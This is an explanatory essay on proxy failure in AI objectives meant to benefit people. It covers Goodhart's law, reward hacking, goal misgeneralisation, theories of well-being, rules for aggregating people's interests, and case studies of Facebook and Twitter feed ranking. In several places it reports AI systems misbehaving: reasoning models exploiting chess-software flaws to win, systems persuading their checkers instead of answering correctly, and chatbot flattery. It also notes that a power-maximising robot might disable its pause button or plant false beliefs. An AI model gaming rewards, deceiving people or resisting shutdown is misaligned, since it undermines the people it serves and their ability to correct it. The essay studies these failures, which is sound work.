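# Can an AI's objective for human benefit be specified without proxy failure?

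## What is a proxy objective, and how does one fail?

Developers train a machine-learning system by choosing a numerical score, called an objective function, rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings to improve the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats many, if not all, kinds of machine learning as having this form, whether the score is an error to minimise or a reward to maximise, since the two are mathematically interchangeable.

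In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward. The system, called an agent, acts, a reward function assigns a number to what it did, and training makes actions with high numbers more likely. The developers' intentions affect training only through that number. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to make people healthier, wiser or happier, because no instrument measures how well a person's life is going. Developers have to train on something they can measure and hope that it correlates with what they care about.

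For a chatbot, even a measurable objective is hard to write down, because no formula identifies a good answer. Developers usually get round this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. RLHF is one of several training stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) also lists pre-training, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check.

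### The true objective and its stand-in

Suppose a company builds a walking coach app to improve its users' health. Health is the true objective, which is what the company or the users would want the app to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. Phones count steps, so the company trains the app to raise users' daily step count. The step count is the proxy objective, the measurable stand-in that the training rewards.

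At first this works well. Someone who has sat in a chair all day gets a reminder and walks for twenty minutes, which improves both their step count and their health. Then the company trains the app harder. Trial and error shows that messages at eleven at night add steps, that messages shaming a man with a sore knee about a broken streak will keep him walking, and that some users will swing the phone while they watch television. The step count keeps rising even as the man's knee gets worse.

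Proxy failure occurs when pursuing the proxy objective leads to worse results by the true objective. When a trained system scores highly by means its designers did not want, this is usually called reward hacking. Optimisation pressure is how far and how hard training pushes towards high scores, and researchers often measure it as distance from the system's starting behaviour.

The pattern in the example, improvement followed by decline, is common in simulation, though far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built many small artificial worlds, gave each a true reward and a set of imperfect proxies, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. In the rest, it was still at its peak when the pressure was greatest. The percentage depends on which worlds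 and proxies they sampled, so it doesn't measure the failure rate of real products, but it does show that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to become harmful.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the quantity of money, choosing whichever measure of it had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), published on a central-banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most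 people know is from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither sentence explains why the measure becomes unreliable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The mildest is regressional. Take a survey that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The answer depends partly on how their lives are going and partly on the weather and last night's sleep. In the simplest model

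M = G + noise,

where G is the true objective and M the measure. Whoever selects for high M also selects for lucky noise. If G and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a person who scores four points above average is, in expectation, only two points above average in truth. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can escape this. Nothing actually collapses, though, and they concede that their categories do not match Goodhart's original remark.

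Regressional error isn't always harmful. As Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* points out, in a bell-curve model like this one, choosing the highest M is still the best available way to get a high G. The error becomes harmful when the estimates for some options are much noisier than for others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five that lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. No estimate is biased, but the action with the highest estimate will probably be one that loses money.

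In the extremal variant, pressure pushes the system outside the range where anyone checked the measure. A survey of office workers who walk between 2,000 and 10,000 steps a day might find a straight-line relationship between steps and health, but it would include nobody who walks 40,000. That line may only approximate a curve that bends just outside the surveyed range, or the relationship itself may change past some boundary. The 0-to-10 survey has such a boundary at the top, because a person who already answers 10 cannot report that life has improved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones, since behaviour changes sharply as the system gets more powerful. Arbital gives the extreme example of a machine that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness and fills the world with microscopic smiley faces. Making people happy would also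 produce more smiles than usual, but producing as many smiles as possible involves no happy people.

Causal failure comes from changing the measure directly instead of changing what causes it. Suppose happy people send more cheerful messages. A phone maker that wants happier customers could have its keyboard suggest an exclamation mark after every sentence. Measured cheerfulness would rise, but nobody would be happier, and the messages would no longer show who was already happy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) outlines how the same failure could occur in chatbots. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training a chatbot against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

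The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals. If an insurer gives discounts for steps, some customers will attach their phones to their dogs. Campbell's law, a version of this from social science, holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. With AI, the other party can be the trained system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022, on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate their proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. In 2025, Maier and colleagues cited an experiment in which reasoning models were told to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

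### A wrong objective, or a mislearned one

In all of these cases, the system pursues the objective it was trained on, but that objective is wrong. Researchers call this misspecification. The standard example is a boat-racing agent that circles forever collecting checkpoint points and never finishes the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an example closer to human benefit. In one experiment, systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people checking them, but got no better at finding the right answer. Another example is the flattery that chatbots learn from user approval.

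A different fault can produce equally bad behavior even when the objective is written correctly. Suppose the company with the walking coach acquires a perfect measure of health and rewards the app only for improving it. All of its test users are office workers, for whom more walking nearly always helps. On those users, "improve this person's health" and "get this person to walk more" earn identical rewards, so the app may learn the second goal instead of the first. It would then tell a runner with a stress fracture to walk.

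Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Earlier work had described it in reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to cover any learning system and documented several new cases. In one case, an agent was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared its world with an expert bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it, avoiding obstacles but collecting repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. That failure also led to a lower score, since an agent that stood still or moved at random would have scored around zero.

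Language models do this too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice arithmetic questions where the correct answer was always option A and only correct answers were rewarded. On shuffled questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some models worked out the right number and chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 19% of questions according to a numerical check and 66% according to an AI judge. Some larger models kept solving the problems under the same reward, so this kind of training can cause mislearning but doesn't always do so.

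Maier and colleagues argue that some gap of this kind is unavoidable even with a perfect specification. A model has limited capacity, its training data are a finite sample of the world, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best solution. Each of these limits makes the model's behavior depart from the specified objective. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it establishes little about the size of the gap, which matters a good deal. More varied training can shrink the gap. In a simple game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes in which monsters were nearly always present, and it kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. Training on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, stopped this behavior.

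Changing the objective later is a less reliable fix. Brown and Young trained maze-running agents to seek one object and then retrained them to seek another, across more than a hundred training sequences. After retraining, the agents still had preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second objective ignored. These are toy agents, and the finding may not apply to large language models.

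*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the two faults can also combine, when a developer specifies a goal badly and the system then generalises badly from it. RLHF is prone to this because the reward model is itself a trained system. Anything it learns wrongly about people's preferences becomes part of the chatbot's specification.

### Three standards for success

Whether anyone can specify an objective for human benefit "without proxy failure" depends on how much the phrase demands.

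The strictest reading of "without proxy failure" is *no divergence*, meaning that the proxy never departs from the true objective, however hard the system pursues it. Regressional error alone rules this out for any noisy measure, including every survey and pedometer.

A weaker standard is *no net harm*, which allows the proxy to depart from the true objective as long as pursuing it never leaves people worse off than they were before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. A system in the weak form can fail the test of no divergence and still do no net harm. Net harm is measured from the starting point, whereas Karwowski and colleagues counted declines from a peak, and an agent can decline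 some way from its peak and still do better than when it started. The result also depends on whether harm is judged on average or for each person. If the walking coach slightly improves the health of a million users but ruins one man's knee, it meets the standard on average but not for him.

The most permissive standard, *timely correction*, allows the proxy to depart from the true objective and cause harm, as long as someone notices and corrects it before the damage is serious or permanent. This makes the objective easier to specify but requires more oversight. Someone has to monitor something other than the proxy, since the company's step-count dashboard will look excellent throughout. They also cannot count on knowing beforehand when to look because, as Maier and colleagues argue, if the true goal has no formula, no one can locate in advance the point at which a measure becomes harmful.

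The harm must also be reversible. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a small world where it earned reward by felling trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The agent became good at felling, cleared nearly all the trees, earned almost no reward for a long time, and eventually learned to cut sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent felled the last tree and had nothing left to learn from.

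A correction that appears to work may be incomplete. Mishra and colleagues trained their option-A models for 200 more steps on arithmetic questions with properly shuffled answers. Some recovered, but on a small set of general-knowledge questions, which neither round of training had included, two of the three runs of one model still chose option A about 84% of the time.

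## What would "human benefit" have to mean to serve as an objective?

All three standards compare a proxy with a true objective, so using them requires knowing, at least roughly, what the true objective is. This is harder for human benefit than it was in the walking coach example. Almost everyone agrees that a ruined knee is bad for its owner, but people agree much less about what makes a whole life go well.

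Philosophers call the subject of this disagreement well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Money doesn't qualify, since it is good only for what it buys. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, following Derek Parfit. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces his 1984 wording. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils that person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. An AI developer could also aim to make people wiser, or give them more power to pursue their own goals.

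### Pleasure and desire

The case for pleasant experience is that it's hard to see how something could be good for a person if it never affected how their life felt. Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, states the view as the claim that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary tank that gives its occupant a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people say they would refuse to enter it, apparently because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do.

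Researchers can measure experience by having people's phones buzz at random moments and asking them to rate how they feel. A system that controlled the phones could learn to buzz when people were laughing, which would be a failure by the hedonist's own standard. It could also keep people pleasantly sedated all day. Their reports would then be accurate, and a hedonist would have to count the result as a success. An objective can therefore fail because the instrument mismeasures what is good according to the theory, or because the theory is wrong about what is good.

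Desire theories are attractive because they leave each person in charge of their own life, but people often want things because they are misinformed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request but doesn't help him. This pushes desire theorists towards informed preferences, meaning what Fred would want if he knew the facts. Some go further, to reflective endorsement, meaning what he would still approve of after informed and unpressured thought. Each step makes the target more plausible but harder to observe, since we can see which box Fred chose but not what he would choose after a year of careful reflection.

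Economists and machine-learning researchers therefore tend to start from actual choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which the probability that a person chooses option c rises with the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here U is how much the person values an outcome, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. An algorithm infers U from many observed choices, but the same choices fit more than one U. A man who buys cigarettes every day may value smoking and choose well, or value his health and choose badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that people consistently choose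 what they like least.

A strong optimiser could also raise the score by making people want things that are easier to supply. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfied preferences cannot distinguish this from respecting people's agency.

### Life satisfaction, with a worked example

Life-satisfaction surveys are close to desire theories because respondents judge whether their life as a whole is the way they want it. *The Satisfaction With Life Scale* (Diener, Emmons and colleagues, 1985) introduced one of the best-known of these surveys. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, respondents rate five statements, such as "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. TBIMS, an American research programme on brain injury, publishes score bands in which 20 to 24 is average and 10 to 14 means dissatisfied.

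The scale is statistically reliable, since answers to its five items correlate with one another and people's scores are fairly stable over time. But Diener and colleagues deliberately made it narrow, and it doesn't cover loneliness or pleasant mood.

Suppose a company runs a companion app with 100 users, who average 20 on this scale. Twenty of them score 12 each, and one month those twenty stop answering the survey. The average among the remaining 80 is 22, although nobody is better off. If the company trains the app to raise that average, the training will reward anything the app does that makes unhappy users stop answering, including ignoring their messages.

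The company could close this loophole by counting the missing users at their last known score, but another would remain. The statement about an ideal life compares a user's life with their ideal, so the app can raise the answer by improving people's lives or by persuading them to expect less. The ancient Stoics recommended something close to expecting less, so the survey alone isn't enough to determine whether this is proxy failure. That depends on the theory of well-being behind the survey.

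### Lists of goods

The best argument for an objective list is that people can be content because they have learned to expect little. A woman whose parents kept her out of school may be content with her life, but she is still missing something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. An objective list easily accounts for the woman's case because it can count education as good whether or not anyone asks for it.

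The standard objection is that somebody has to write the list, and it may include things a particular person doesn't care about or omit things that matter. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* mentions a list by the philosopher William Frankena that begins with life, consciousness and activity, runs to dozens of entries, and is still surely incomplete. A missing entry matters little to human readers, because they fill it in with common sense, but Yudkowsky argues that a machine would not. If human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the programmers transfer ten of them, a powerful system will completely disregard the rest. It might, for instance, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

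Psychologists measure flourishing with instruments such as the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It uses self-reports to measure an objective list of goods, so a chatbot could raise a man's relationships score by making him feel loved, even if nobody in his life loved him. On an objective list theory, he would be no better off despite the higher score.

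### Wisdom

Some decisions leave a person with no settled preference to satisfy. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds, including choices between values that share no common scale and choices whose outcome changes what the chooser wants. A couple deciding whether to have a child can't simply consult their preferences, because becoming parents will change what they want. The paper mainly concerns making machines wiser, but it describes human wisdom as a set of strategies for such intractable problems, which also explains why one might want AI to make people wiser.

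Psychologists don't agree on what wisdom consists of. Johnson and colleagues list five theories and two attempts at a consensus. One of these, the Common Wisdom Model, requires a wise person to be morally grounded and oriented towards the common good. The Wise Reasoning Model includes only intellectual humility, seeking out other people's viewpoints, integrating them, and flexibility about uncertainty and change, so a skilled con man could satisfy it.

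Wise-reasoning scales typically ask people to recall a difficult situation and report how far they reasoned in these ways. A system could raise the scores by teaching its users to say "I could be wrong" and "I can see both sides" without changing any of their decisions. Wisdom is also not guaranteed to benefit the person who acquires it. For example, someone who comes to see their marriage more clearly may become less satisfied with their life.

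### Power to pursue one's own goals

Human power has the advantage, as an objective, that the system doesn't need to know what anyone wants. A person who can reach many different goals can pick the good ones for themselves. Researchers had already trained AI agents to increase the influence of one person's actions on their surroundings, an information-theoretic quantity they call empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure instead how many goals a person can effectively reach. Their formula for the power of person h in situation s is

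W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

For each possible goal g, V is the probability that the person would achieve it, allowing for their limited knowledge, their mistakes and other people's behaviour. The formula raises each probability to the power ζ (zeta), adds the results and takes the logarithm, which gives the person's power in bits. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has three bits of power.

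The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes the person can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 + 1 = 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each of which the person can reach half the time, so it gives 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits.

Because people make mistakes, having more options doesn't always give them more power. If each action serves a different goal, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the system would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) actions, where β again measures how reliably the person chooses. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 actions. Beyond that, the greater chance of picking the wrong one outweighs the benefit of having another option.

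A test of the idea used a small grid world with one simulated person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the test included nobody who could have been made worse off by opening the door.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their measure is itself a proxy. Maximising it could drive the aspects of power it omits into very bad states, which is one reason their robot favours high-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one. They also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another where accurate beliefs would make those people's goals harder to reach. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, and it might also disable its pause button if it judged itself helpful enough. The pause button matters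 most here because people must be able to stop a system whose objective has turned out to be wrong if they are to correct it in time.

Another weakness of the formula is that it gives every goal the same weight, so the score depends on how the modeller divides the world into goals. If the list contains eight shades of wallpaper and eight careers, a choice among the shades is worth exactly as much as a choice among the careers. A strong optimiser could supply enormous numbers of trivial, easily provided choices. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) ties the same approach more closely to Sen's capability theory of welfare and, like Heitzig and Potham, counts the capability to bring about any conditions a person might desire. Developers therefore don't have to decide which goals matter, but the measure can't distinguish trivial choices from serious ones.

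Researchers can compute these probabilities in a simulation, but not for a real person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead defines disempowerment so that researchers can look for it in real conversations with AI assistants. Under this definition, an assistant is potentially disempowering if it substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, even with good intentions. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single chat transcripts, so they couldn't measure what a user was able to do a month later.

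### Defining the target by reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid choosing among these goods. He wanted a very advanced AI to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

The procedure starts with a detailed model of each person's mind and then changes that model. For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The system predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his earlier plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

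After extrapolating many people in this way, the system looks for wishes on which they agree. Yudkowsky gives three reasons for caution. The extrapolation may be unpredictable (spread), contradict itself (muddle), or produce a result that is hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). As these problems grow, the system should do less, and it should need much stronger agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. By the end of the same essay, he had begun to doubt whether these last rules should be built in from the start.

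The proposal's best feature is that the programmers don't have to get morality right. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead programmed it to work out what they would want after learning more, their mistake might not have been permanent.

But someone still has to write the first version of the procedure, and Yudkowsky accepts that different first versions might lead to different final answers. He jokes that a process could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and still be labeled "volition-extrapolating". *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a related worry. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract puzzle. If learning and thinking can turn the first kind of concern into the second,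 it's unclear in what sense the result is still what the hunter-gatherer wanted.

Checking the output is also difficult. Extrapolation is meant to improve on what people think now, so whether the answers look acceptable to them now is a poor test. Arbital warns that a project that tried a dozen definitions until one passed would probably have found the first definition whose remaining flaws were all hidden. This is Goodhart's law applied to the definition of the goal, with "looks acceptable to us" as the proxy. Arbital considers extrapolated volition far too hard a target for a first attempt at advanced AI. The concept is better understood as a description of a true objective than as something a developer could train on.

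### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to start from a person's preferences, idealised or not. People construct preferences out of reasons and values, and a preference on its own is just an ordering of two options. Suppose a user picks a short answer over a long one. She may be in a hurry, or she may have noticed that the long one was padded. Her reason affects what we should expect her to want tomorrow, but the recorded preference doesn't show which reason she had.

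They also argue that some values can't be put on a single scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a small cash bonus added to either option would decide it, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to assign each option a number, which implies a preference or an indifference that she doesn't have.

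Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms appropriate to its role. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which includes helping someone understand a hard choice without favoring an option. They point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because the people who compare answers usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what would make their own lives go well.

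This makes the problem smaller. A system that drafts letters can do its job without a theory of the good life, and the paper accepts that a single numerical reward may be adequate for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip. But there would still be a proxy, because developers would train the assistant on people's judgments about good assistance, and those people can be mistaken or charmed. The judgments would stand in for a norm instead of a preference, and they could differ from it in all the same ways.

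### If people have no true values

A more radical position is that no one has a hidden function V in their head, their true values, against which to compare a system's results. Proxy failure seems to assume such a function, so without one the proxy has nothing to miss. To extract values from a person, an observer has to decide which behaviours count, at what moment, how to handle contradictions, and how to extend the answer to situations the person has never met. Different decisions produce different values, and nothing about the person makes one set of decisions correct.

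That seems right as a description of people, but it mostly restates the problem. The walking coach has left the man with the sore knee in pain, unable to do things he enjoys, and with an outcome he would reject on reflection. We can call this a failure as long as the reasonable interpretations of his values agree that he is worse off, even if they don't reduce to a single function. Where the interpretations disagree, as they may in the emigration case, there may be no fact about whether the system failed, and it makes no sense to demand *no divergence* from the person's true values. *No net harm* and *timely correction* still apply wherever the interpretations agree.

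The absence of true values doesn't make proxies any safer either. The usual arguments from Goodhart's law assume a perfect target only to show that proxies can miss it. Without that target, a strong optimiser can also choose whichever interpretation of people's values is easiest to satisfy. If a man says on Monday that he wants to stop gambling and on Friday that he wants to place a bet, a system rewarded for satisfying preferences will do better by acting on the Friday preference, because it is easier to satisfy.

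### Adding people together

Everything so far concerns one person at a time. A system that serves many people also needs a rule for combining their interests, and a theory of individual well-being doesn't supply one.

The classic argument for adding them up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that everyone shares the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever all the people do. Then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

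U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for making them equal, based on what someone would choose without knowing which person they would be. Equal weights also require a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a scale exists in general, since even one person's values may not share a common scale.

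Developers already combine people's judgments, often without deliberately choosing a rule for doing so. RLHF pools comparisons from many raters, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a finding that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank. Ranks don't record how strongly raters feel. If 60 raters find a joke mildly amusing and 40 find it humiliating, a response with the joke beats one without it. A developer could give more weight to the people who would be harmed most, or give some of them a veto, but each is a moral choice that can't be settled by collecting more ratings.

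The choice can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees on how to measure individual benefit. Take Heitzig and Potham's measure, and suppose a system can either give two people four options each, or give one of them two options and the other a hundred. Adding up the bits gives 4 for the equal split and about 7.6 for the unequal one, so a system that maximised the sum would choose inequality. Heitzig and Potham use a different rule:

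U = −(Σ_h X_h^−ξ)^η

X = 2^W is the effective number of goals a person can reach. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the rule resists inequality between people, and η (eta) does the same across time. With ξ = 1, the sum inside the brackets is ¼ + ¼ = 0.50 for the equal split and ½ + 1/100 = 0.51 for the unequal one. The smaller sum wins, so the system chooses the equal split, and it would do so even if the second person stood to gain a million options. The paper sets ξ = 1 so that no gain to any one other person who already has a binary choice can make up for taking away someone's last binary choice, though gains to several people at once still can.

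Extrapolated volition also needs a rule for weighing people's wishes against each other. Yudkowsky rejects majority voting, and would let a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity counter a weak, confused one of 60%. That protects minorities who care deeply, but some ways of counting intensity also favor people who care deeply about hurting others. Arbital reports a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in a bargaining scheme where a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would give up almost the entire future to avoid it, so the 1% could demand that much in the talks.

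Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the affected groups negotiate norms for each kind of system than aggregate everyone's preferences. This is less demanding than getting everyone to agree on a single ranking of all possible outcomes. Where no actual agreement is available, they suggest using norms that people would agree to. A developer would have to estimate those norms, much as Yudkowsky's system would have to estimate what Fred would want if he knew more.

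## What happened when platforms and health systems optimised measures of people's good?

Companies and hospitals already use things they can count to decide which posts people see and which patients get extra nursing.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

At the end of 2017, Facebook published a summary of academic research on social media and well-being. It concluded that passively scrolling past other people's posts may make users feel worse, while exchanging messages and comments with people they care about can do them good. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his product teams a new goal, "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would put friends and family ahead of businesses and publishers and favour posts that started conversations. The stated aim was well-being,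 and Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* treats the interactions as a proxy for it.

Facebook also had a commercial motive. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

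Staff had just over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* by CNN's Metz. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and ran experiments to see which feedback led people to write more posts of their own. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a comment of at least about five words earned 30. The company could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

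Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A photo of a new baby that draws 100 likes and two proper comments from friends scores 100 + 2 × 30 = 160. A post that draws 20 quarrelsome comments from strangers and no likes scores 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180. The formula doesn't measure whether comments are kind. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey work looked limited because Facebook did not appear to have asked people about the content of posts or comments.

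The change worked by the company's own figures. The fall in comments slowed, more people used Facebook each day, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users told Facebook's data scientists in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was now doing best. A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed struggled to find readers for its posts about animals and self-care. In November a Facebook researcher found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. By April 2019 one Polish political party had told Facebook that the new ranking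 had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Publishers and parties worked out what the score rewarded and supplied more of it. But some of these witnesses had interests of their own. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame an algorithm for it. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Partnership on AI notes that nobody published an evaluation of how the change affected well-being. The documents are good evidence that the score rewarded hostility and diverged from what users wanted in their feeds, but they don't show whether users' lives went worse on average.

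Facebook was slow to correct its algorithm. One part of it boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She reported back to colleagues: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the interaction score, the proxy that needed repair, so Zuckerberg would accept the repair only if it did not materially lower that score.

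Later in 2020 Facebook cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, internal research had found more misinformation and toxicity in posts that drew many angry reactions, and users disliked getting those reactions on their own posts. Metz found that staff had hesitated between zero and half a point, and had asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests of a ranking that gave less weight to expected comments and shares on political posts.

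### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Facebook had at least surveyed people about what they found meaningful. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for two minutes. This treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, but behaviour can be poor evidence of that, just as a smoker's daily cigarettes can be poor evidence of his values.

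Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked the inference by asking people. For each of 806 American users recruited in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in shuffled order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological tweets reflect a user's choice of whom to follow, so differences between the two sets show what the ranking adds.

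The researchers measured those differences in standard deviations, where by the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards their authors' political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other political side (−0.17). Readers said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking, so the company's usage figures improved even though the ranking selected political tweets that people said they wanted less.

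Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person was shown 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the person wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by people on the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

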